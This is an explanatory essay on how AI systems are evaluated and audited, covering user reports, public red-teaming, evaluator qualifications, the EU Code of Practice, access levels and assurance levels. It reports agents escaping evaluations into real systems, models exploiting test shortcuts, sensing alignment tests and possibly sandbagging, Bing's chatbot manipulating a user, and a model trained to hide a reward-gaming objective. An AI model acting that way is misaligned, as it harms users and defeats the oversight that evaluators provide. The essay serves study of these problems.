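Users can't see how a developer runs its models, and the developer itself may miss serious events. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. People using ChatGPT at the time had no way to notice. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI itself learned of the incident only a week later and then added more monitoring.

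The same is true of safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A member of the public who tested the filters during those months could have found that they worked every time, without learning that they were off for contractors.

Finding such events requires searching more records than any person could read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company looked for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the real internet.

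A first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

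The second search is much stronger evidence than the first, but it could not find misconduct that left no sign of internet access. Claude may also overlook the same things in a transcript that an earlier Claude overlooked when it acted.

Professionals also treat uneventful use as evidence of safety. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March, the evaluators said that weeks of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 without a major incident had raised their confidence. That is reasonable, because after a public release many people can run into a fault and complain about it. But the January incident had involved an early version of the same model, and nobody had noticed it yet. It happened during a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's point about public use, but it does show that the strength of such evidence depends on how carefully people have looked for incidents.

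### How far specialists get

One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines these kinds of evidence in a formal argument about misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developers and users did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of what remained. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from very low in February.

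Part of the case relies on experience with earlier models, which is again an argument from uneventful use. Anthropic lists ways its conclusion could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring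 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the fact that it agreed. A model might fail to cause a catastrophe because it is unable to, because it has no tendency to, or because something would stop it. If evaluators' confidence rests mainly on the model's inability, their conclusion gets weaker as models become more capable, even if nothing else changes. METR's review was also fairly light, since it worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

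Safety is hard to judge partly because, as Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

Other evaluators are more positive about what they have learned. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. He also said that it is very difficult to make test results informative about settings outside the test. These statements are compatible, because evaluators have good evidence about the models and situations they examined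 but much less about next year's models or situations nobody thought to create. A user who has seen no problems in six months has less evidence than evaluators do in both cases.

### What users found first

Users have nevertheless found serious faults before any published test did. Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group on February 7, 2023. Within ten days, users had posted conversations in which it insisted that the year was 2022 and scolded a man who disagreed. It told a student in Munich that its rules were more important than not harming him. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

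Microsoft said the chatbot could become repetitive or stray from its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. On February 17, the company limited sessions to five turns. It reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A tester who asked only a few questions would probably have missed the problem, but thousands of curious users had longer conversations.

These conversations established that the fault existed, but like other shared screenshots, they could not show how common it was, and Roose had deliberately pushed the chatbot. A user had described similar rudeness on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022, after using an earlier trial version. The behaviour was still there in February, so an accurate early report from a user does not always lead to a fix.

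In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They had found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and alleged that it had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denies that it caused his death, but acknowledged the same month that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. More families sued in the following months. A lawsuit contains one side's allegations, and a court has to decide what caused a death. But the families' records were valuable to evaluators because they contained months of conversation with a vulnerable person, which no ordinary test set did.

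People who don't use a system sometimes discover its harms. Around the start of 2026, women found that people on the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to undress them in photographs. Their complaints established the harm, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, then estimated its scale from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had produced in eleven days. It estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualised and that some 23,000 of those appeared to show children.

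### Public testing events and user audits

Organisers can also invite the public to look for faults. At DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tested models from eight companies in August 2023. The organisers hid the models' names and gave each person 50 minutes and a choice of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to state something false or discriminatory. One student got a model to agree that 9 + 10 = 21. Participants held 17,469 conversations in total, and the judges accepted about 15% as successful.

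The organisers found that successful attempts were often hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting, which suggests that well-meaning users could run into some of the same errors. Participants were trying to score points, so the 15% isn't a failure rate for everyday use. They also had only fifty minutes, which left little time for long conversations like those in which the Bing chatbot had gone wrong. An event like this is better for finding new kinds of faults than for measuring them.

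Users also organise such searches themselves. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) examines cases in which people noticed a product's harmful behaviour during normal use and investigated it together. Typically, one person notices a problem, others hear about it and test guesses about the cause, and the company may then make a change.

One case began in September 2020, when a user noticed that Twitter's automatic preview of a photograph kept showing him, a white man, and cutting out his Black colleague. Other users posted their own tests. In the best known, the preview showed the Republican senator Mitch McConnell rather than Barack Obama, wherever their faces were in the picture. But when a researcher tried 92 pairs of faces, the preview showed the Black person 52 times and the white person 40 times. With so few pairs, that result was compatible with no bias or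 with a small bias in either direction.

Twitter's own researchers then ran a much larger test. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) reports a difference from equal treatment of 4% in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. The users had been right that there was a bias, but their examples made it look far stronger than it was. The bias arose partly because the software cropped around the single point it rated most likely to attract attention, so a tiny difference in rating could decide who appeared. Twitter stopped cropping most photographs automatically.

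Such audits depend on many people noticing the same fault, which is less likely if it affects a small group. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool that lets one person investigate a whole system. The user rates a small number of online comments for toxicity. The tool compares her ratings with those of many earlier raters, predicts how she would rate thousands of other comments, and shows her where the audited system's output differs from those predictions.

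Seventeen people without technical training used an auditing tool on a popular program for detecting toxic comments. They found problems that formal audits had already identified, and others that had received little attention. For example, the program missed veiled hate and wrongly flagged slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. Most of a user's "ratings" in such an audit are the tool's predictions of how she would rate comments, so she has to read the comments behind a pattern before reporting it. Still, the study is strong evidence that people who live with a system's errors test for problems that experts don't think of.

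### Turning a report into a test

Suppose a patient tells her clinic that the chatbot said she could have breakfast before a fasting blood test. A single report like this becomes much stronger evidence if somebody follows it up.

1. **Record.** The manager saves the whole conversation from the clinic's logs, with the date, the model's version, its instructions and the policy sheet it used. A screenshot of the last answer would leave out the earlier messages that may have caused it.
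2. **Reproduce.** She sends the same messages in 20 new conversations, and the chatbot makes the error in three. If it had never made the error, she would still keep the report, since the provider may have changed the model in the meantime.
3. **Measure the rate.** Three in 20 is the rate for this one conversation. To learn how many patients are affected, she draws 200 past questions about blood tests at random and has the answers marked against a clinician's list. Two are wrong, or 1%.
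4. **Find the cause.** She changes one detail at a time. The chatbot makes the error in 12 of 40 conversations that mention an afternoon appointment, and in one of 40 that don't. The policy sheet turns out to allow breakfast before minor procedures in the afternoon, and the chatbot has applied that rule to blood tests.

She corrects the sheet and keeps the 80 conversations as a test to run whenever the sheet or the model changes. If a report concerns something that could help people do serious harm, she should send it privately to the developer instead of posting it or trying to reproduce it herself.

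Similarly, when OpenAI's auditor agents expose a gap in its tests, the company first checks that the finding is real, then builds a fixed test to compare models and try out fixes.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI worked with clinicians to define good and bad responses, then tested its models on difficult conversations. An updated version of GPT-5 gave acceptable responses in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version.

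The test set consisted of hard cases, so 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. A fixed test also becomes less informative if developers train models on it or on very similar cases, because scores can then rise faster than behaviour improves. Evaluators can withhold some cases from developers and write new ones based on later reports, including reports of conversations that went wrong after the model passed.

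## What knowledge and experience evaluators need

Evaluators need subject expertise, measurement expertise, skill in operating AI models, and an understanding of the situation of the people affected. A clinician can define a good reply to a suicidal user, but she may not know how to draw a fair sample of conversations, or how to run a model so that the results apply to the version the public uses. Operating skill means knowing how models behave and how to run them. Someone with this skill can bring out what a model is able to do and can tell a refusal from an inability. Understanding the people affected includes knowing how they phrase their questions and what they do with the answers.

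All four kinds of knowledge help with a report like the one about breakfast before a fasting blood test. A clinician knows the chatbot's advice was wrong. Someone with measurement expertise can work out how many patients receive it. Someone with operating skill can check which policy sheet the chatbot had in front of it. A receptionist knows that some patients work nights and eat "breakfast" at six in the evening, so she can suggest a test question the other three would probably have missed.

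### Five claims and who can test them

| Claim | Knowledge that matters most | What else the evaluator needs | Can one person do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It explains things clearly | What the readers already know and where they get lost | Enough subject expertise to see that the explanation is right | Yes, for readers she knows well |
| It gives sound medical advice | Subject expertise in the right branch of medicine | Measurement expertise, and knowledge of what patients leave out | Occasionally, on a narrow topic |
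| It can replace a junior programmer | Experience of supervising junior programmers | Operating skill with agents, and a fair comparison with people | Perhaps, for her own team's work |
| It could help someone make a weapon | Subject expertise in that weapon, and operating skill | A way to measure help to novices, and knowledge of what attackers can already do | No |
| It has no hidden aims | Operating skill, including the study of activity inside the network | Measurement expertise, and information about the model's training | No, and no team can yet confirm it |

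Experts can be poor judges of clarity because they fill gaps in an explanation without noticing. A teacher who wants to know whether a chatbot explains fractions well can show its explanation to her pupils and then give them a fractions problem to solve.

To judge whether a model could replace a junior programmer, an evaluator needs to know what juniors do besides writing code, such as asking about an unclear request. The evaluator also needs skill in testing models, because even a senior engineer can be badly misled by looking only at the scores. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the first results suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate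 fell to about six hours.

Even very good evaluators can lack the expertise to assess some dangerous fields. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR considered Anthropic's argument that automating AI research would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought the argument was likely to be correct but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

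Specialists are also needed to judge whether a plan would work. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise that Anthropic used in assessing biological risk. Of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. Expert graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants were probably right that the model saved them time, but that impression could not show whether their plans would work.

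No profession trains people to find hidden aims. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but Apollo also read its reasoning and found clear signs in 52% of the samples that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples. An evaluator without skill in operating AI models might have reported only the correct answers. Even Apollo could say only that it found little sign of deliberate underperformance when it looked in a particular way.

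### The EU's written standard

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is probably the most explicit written standard for evaluators' qualifications. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. On the timetable in Hill (2025), *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them for new models since August 2026 and will be able to do so for existing models from August 2027. The Code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and was drafted on the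 assumption that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, lists the Code among the rules that the company's compliance framework covers.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a team that tests a model must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The chapter gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

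- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that other researchers have reviewed or that is in wide use;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or comparable experience if the field is new.

The word "or" joins these examples, and each can indicate either technical expertise or knowledge of the risk. A virologist with a PhD therefore meets the first example even if she has never tested a language model. The team as a whole still needs both kinds of knowledge, so to meet the standard, a company has to consider what each member contributes, not just how many have doctorates.

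The chapter sets firmer requirements for outside evaluators, who need significant expertise in the risk as well as skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect commercial secrets. If a company searches early and still can't find qualified outsiders, it may go ahead without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

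Of the four kinds of knowledge, the standard covers subject knowledge well and operating skill fairly well. For example, evaluators must be at least as good at eliciting a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. The list of qualifications doesn't mention statistics or test design, although the chapter requires valid and reproducible tests, which nobody can produce without knowing both.

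The chapter mentions the situation of the people affected mainly in its introductory principles, where the signatories recognise the value of consulting "expert or lay representatives" of society. Evaluators need little knowledge of that situation to test whether a model can design a toxin. But the chapter also covers large-scale manipulation, and an evaluator would struggle to judge whether a message would manipulate pensioners in rural Poland without knowing something about them.

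### Matching skills to the job

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the expertise an outside evaluator needs depends on the job. The Forum is an industry group of leading AI developers, so its report describes what these companies look for when they hire evaluators.

An outsider who repeats a developer's tests needs technical proficiency and a good grasp of statistics. A reviewer of test methods must be able to tell, for instance, whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles. Anyone who checks a company's whole safety argument needs practice in spotting bad reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. People who test safeguards by attacking them need both experience of such attacks and knowledge of the subject, such as chemistry, because a filter that catches a chemical's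 usual name may miss the same chemical written in another notation.

The Forum notes that experts who combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field "remain scarce". The usual solution is a team, but its members need to understand enough of each other's work to catch errors that none of them would notice alone. Suppose a chemist marks a model's answer as incompetent because it stops halfway through a procedure. An engineer could see from the log that a filter cut the answer off. But if the engineer only adds up the chemist's marks, the team will mistake the filter's effect for a lack of ability in the model.

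Operating skill also includes keeping a model under control during a test. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) described incidents at two outside testing partners in which the test settings and controls, combined with the abilities of recent models, let model activity go beyond the intended limits. A computer security expert who has only tested ordinary software might underestimate this risk.

OpenAI's playbook focuses on what a report should contain and says little about who should do the testing. Evaluators should first state whether they are testing the claim that a model has a capability, that its safeguards withstand attack, or that it does better than another model. Each claim requires a different set-up. They should also report how they looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance.

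The report should also state the computing budget. When UK AISI raised the budget in a test of hacking skills from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. The institute would have been wrong to call the result at 10 million tokens the model's limit. Readers who know the budget can take this into account, even if they know nothing about the evaluator. OpenAI is one of the companies assessed in such reports, but these requirements would expose a weak test whether the result was good or bad for the company.

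Neither document proposes a licence for evaluators or a formal accreditation scheme. In 2025 the Forum said that standards for qualification and accreditation were at an early stage, and OpenAI hopes its 2026 recommendations will influence national and international standards. But these recommendations are about reports, so an accrediting body would still have to decide what makes a person or organisation competent.

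### Credentials, track records and known answers

The best argument for credentials is that they are quick to check. A hospital can confirm in minutes that someone is a registered doctor, while reading her past evaluations properly could take days. Requiring a credential also excludes people who know nothing about the subject, which is useful when hundreds of people offer opinions on a new model.

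Credentials are less useful for the other kinds of knowledge, partly because the field is so young. Three years of experience is a sensible minimum for a nurse, but some of what an AI evaluator learned three years ago is out of date, because many evaluators then tested models only as chatbots, not as agents. A young researcher who has spent the past year reading agents' logs may be better at noticing when an agent cheats than someone with more years in the field.

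A job title in one field is also weak evidence of ability in another. Machine-learning researchers, for example, predicted that AI would save experienced programmers a lot of time in METR's 2025 trial, but it slowed the programmers down. Knowing how the models worked didn't enable the researchers to judge how much AI would help programmers who already knew their projects very well.

A track record is better evidence, as long as it includes the evaluator's mistakes. If one system in 20 has a serious fault, an evaluator who approves every system will be right 95% of the time. A client should therefore ask which faults the evaluator found before anyone else, and which faults were later found in systems she approved. For the gravest risks, there may be no such record, because an evaluator who judges that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe can't point to many past catastrophes that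 she predicted correctly.

Published methods allow other people to look for mistakes, so the Code is right to count them as a qualification. Wide use is weaker evidence, because many people use a benchmark for its easily compared scores even if nobody has shown that it measures what its name suggests.

Evaluators can also take a test with known answers. An accrediting body could prepare ten versions of a chatbot and plant a serious fault in some of them, such as a tendency to reveal personal details when a user claims to be a relative. The evaluator, who doesn't know how many versions are faulty, has to say which ones are. If she guessed, she would have about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right. Some versions have to be sound, because otherwise an evaluator who called every version faulty would get full marks.

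Such a test measures performance instead of background, so a self-taught evaluator could pass it. Its main weakness is that planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. This is especially likely with hidden aims, since nobody knows what a naturally occurring one would look like. An organisation choosing an evaluator could reasonably shortlist candidates by their credentials, then choose among them using a test with known answers, as long as the planted faults are the kind it worries about.

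### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Well-qualified people also make informal judgements, and companies have based safety decisions on those judgements. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the company's published report on the model's tests) included a survey of staff who had used the model. By February 2026, such a survey had become the main evidence for one of the company's decisions.

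Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers. If the model could, the company would have to make a detailed case that it had the risks under control. But passing the automated tests no longer showed whether the model could do the job, because it had reached the limit of most of them. In one test, it made a piece of code 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster.

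Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it. Some of the five in the last two groups gave inconsistent answers. For example, someone could describe the model as a replacement for a researcher but doubt that it could handle a week's work even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could reach the threshold.

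The staff had advantages over any benchmark because they knew the job, had used the model for it, and could describe weaknesses that short tests don't reveal. They reported that the model lost track of large codebases and struggled to change its plans when it learned something new. Anthropic also tried to avoid asking only enthusiasts by including people in maintenance roles, while recognising that people who use a model less know less about what it can do. Choosing evaluators who know the model well can therefore conflict with avoiding enthusiasts, and a sample of 16 people can't resolve that conflict.

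The survey itself was weak, as METR explained in its review. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance, they would all have chosen it, and Anthropic could still have reported "0 of 16". Anthropic also told staff at the start of the survey that it would help decide whether the model had reached the threshold, and one heading was about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

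Anthropic followed up only the answers that suggested higher risk, so corrections could only reduce the number of such answers. If it had also questioned the eleven who answered "unlikely", it might have found that one or two had a harder threshold in mind. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly given the new answer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in comments reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, raised the possibility of groupthink and of professional and social pressure.

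METR nevertheless agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied substantially on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. Anthropic's staff may well have been right, but the survey didn't show it. The company had also called its case more tenuous than for any earlier model and chosen to publish a separate report on the model's risks.

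Anthropic surveyed 18 people for its next major decision of this kind, on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, but this time it didn't. It based its decision mainly on a "qualitative judgment" by the official responsible for its safety policy, who had talked to employees and watched how their research was going. The company admitted that the basis for this judgment was hard to make clear to outsiders.

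Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model ran about 160 more experiments after finishing its work, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. In another, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial, although she had twice asked the model to check its facts. A reader with the right background can judge from such examples what kinds of mistakes the model makes, but not how often it makes them, because Anthropic chose the examples.

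Staff opinions became even harder to interpret as the models improved. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Over the year to October, benchmark scores for the company's models rose at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence for this reason, and because staff had put little effort into their answers.

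Expertise and good access reduce evaluators' uncertainty but don't always remove it. METR's evaluators had both, and spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the public version had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it.

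The surveys may also have asked the wrong question, since a researcher can be right that a model couldn't do her job and still misjudge how much faster her company is moving. In its review of the February survey, METR argued that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing anyone, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

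Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's decisions on risk thresholds "a function of vibes", made after the company gathers a lot of data. He thinks most have been good, though he disagrees with its decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research.

Some judgement is unavoidable when tests can no longer settle a question, but Anthropic could make that judgement easier to check. METR recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally and letting respondents give any percentage. Anthropic could also ask staff to predict which of 20 real research tasks the model will finish next week without help, then compare the predictions with the results over a few rounds to learn whose judgement to trust.

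### A checklist for reading a verdict

Suppose a cardiologist posts this verdict: "I have treated patients for 20 years. I spent a weekend asking this chatbot 40 questions, and it got 39 right. It is safe for patients." The verdict and the details below are invented.

1. What exactly is the claim? "Safe for patients" implies that the answers are right, that patients will understand them and that the chatbot will protect their data. Her test concerns only the first.
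2. Which system did she test, and with what settings? She used the paid version at its highest effort. Most patients will use the free one.
3. Where did the questions come from, and how many were there? She picked them from her teaching notes. Even if they had been a random sample of patients' questions, one error in 40 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%.
4. Was she qualified to judge the answers? Twenty-five questions were about the heart, including the one the chatbot got wrong. The rest were about skin problems and children's illnesses. She knows more about those than a layperson, but she could miss an error that a specialist would catch.
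5. Did she check whether something other than ability explained the score? Several of her teaching cases are online with their solutions, so the chatbot may have seen them in training.
6. Did the test resemble real use? She described every symptom, in order and in medical terms. Patients often leave out the symptom that matters most.
7. What did she compare the chatbot with? Nothing, so her result can't help someone choose between the chatbot and a nurse on the telephone.
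8. Would the test have revealed a problem if there was one? It would have revealed many factual errors about the heart. It couldn't have revealed whether the chatbot gives in when a frightened man insists that his chest pain is indigestion, because she never argued with it.
9. Can other people check the result, and does she gain from it? She published four of the 40 answers. She has no connection with the company.

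Her 20 years of practice matter for the fourth question and help a little with the sixth, but they don't make up for the information missing on the others. Her evidence supports a narrower conclusion. When she, a cardiologist, described 25 heart cases in full to the paid version, it gave 24 answers that she considered correct. A hospital could reasonably decide to pay for a trial with patients on that basis, but not to skip one.

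## Independence, access and time for outside evaluators

Suppose a hospital wants better evidence than the cardiologist's weekend of questions, so it hires a team with all the expertise the job needs. The developer gives the team three days with the public version of the chatbot and keeps the right to approve the report. However skilled they are, the evaluators can't find out what the chatbot would do without its filters, have no time to repeat a test that went wrong, and may have to leave out their worst finding.

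According to *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards were internal. Some of the outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

### What each kind of access can show

The access a developer gives an evaluator affects what she can learn about whether a model could help someone make a toxin.

An outside evaluator who tests the public product can find out what an ordinary user would get. If it gives her working instructions for something dangerous, she has found a serious fault, but if it refuses, it may still be able to produce them. Message limits may also prevent her from running enough trials, and the product is already on sale by the time she tests it.

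A developer can give an outside evaluator a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse requests, and switch off the filters. If the evaluator can also read the model's raw reasoning, she can often see whether it attempted a task and failed or deliberately did not attempt it. Her results still depend on how well she prompts the model.

Access to the model's internals reduces that dependence. An evaluator who can see the probability the model gives to each word can calculate the chance of a particular dangerous sentence in a single run. Without that access, she would have to collect about 30,000 answers to catch a sentence that appears once in 10,000. She can also train the model further on chemistry to bring out knowledge that prompting did not reveal, or look inside the network for signs that it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need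 such access because models can recognise tests.

Outside evaluators with access to the company can read incident reports, compare its internal results with its published ones, and ask staff what worries them. A team that has studied only one model, however thoroughly, may not know that the company uses a stronger one internally, or that somebody skipped a safety check before the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "abstraction error" to judge a company's overall risk from one part of its systems.

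More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off. Even an evaluator who has all the training data would find it very hard to detect a backdoor from a model's answers.

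### The model with a hidden aim

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test of what auditors can discover with different levels of access. Anthropic's researchers gave a model a hidden aim, then asked four teams who knew nothing about it to work out what was wrong.

The hidden aim was to please a reward model, an AI that imitates human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 reward model errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these errors were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which it had only read about, so it had learned to do whatever it believed would score well, beyond the 47 habits it was trained on. It readily admitted this by default, so the researchers also trained it to hide its reasons.

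All four teams could question the model, and three also received a sample of its training data. The teams first investigated freely, and then the researchers told each team about one of the odd behaviours. Each team had to explain what caused that behaviour and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

Auditors found many oddities by chatting with the model, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, but when they asked about the chocolate, they got only a vague answer that it added depth of flavour. Three teams succeeded after finding the few training documents that described the errors, because they could then read the full list or prompt the model for it. In the best-performing team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into patterns people can interpret.

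The team without the training data failed. That alone is weak evidence that lacking the data caused the failure, because if one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be this one. Better evidence is that the other teams found the answer through the documents. An ordinary user, in much the same position as the team that failed, might have noticed the chocolate but could hardly have discovered why it was there.

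The value of looking inside the network is less clear. The researchers later found that a simple search of the training data for text about unintended AI behaviour turned up the documents just as well. But a search for the chocolate omelette brought up only other recipes. The researchers looked at the patterns active while the model wrote the omelette recipe and found some about reward models' errors. Switching these patterns on and off confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

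Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and a real model's faults may not have a neat explanation in a handful of documents. The exercise is also hard to repeat with people because, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, nobody can play the same game again after learning the answer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so other researchers can try their own methods on it.

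### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which could mean almost anything. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make the term more precise:

- **Access Level 1** lets evaluators question several versions of the model, including one without refusal training, with the filters off and the reasoning visible. They also get the model's standing instructions, a summary of the company's own results and details of its safeguards. This might be enough for a minor update.
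- **Access Level 2** adds word probabilities, further training on the evaluators' own data, and a detailed account of how the company ran its tests. It suits a model that is much more capable than the last.
- **Access Level 3** adds full access to the activity inside the network, the company's complete test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. It suits cases where the decision to release a model depends on the result.

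Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the Code, from "best practice" upwards, but acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. They think companies could offer Level 2 now without much risk to their secrets. Level 3 is riskier because someone with that much access might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers.

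Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit of a whole company can justify. The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; questions to several versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, obvious failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
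| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, company records, interviews with staff | Carelessness, cherry-picked results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
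| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, surprise inspections, checks of hardware | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for anything they can't test. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they might report that they repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules. The independence requirements also get stricter. AAL-2 auditors need income from several sources and a waiting period between working for a company and auditing it. At AAL-3, somebody other than the company must pay the auditors.

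In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone had reached, and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to get more work if companies adopt the scheme. But the scheme would make these organisations' reports easier to criticise, because each level comes with a list of what an audit at that level can miss.

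### Twenty business days, or four

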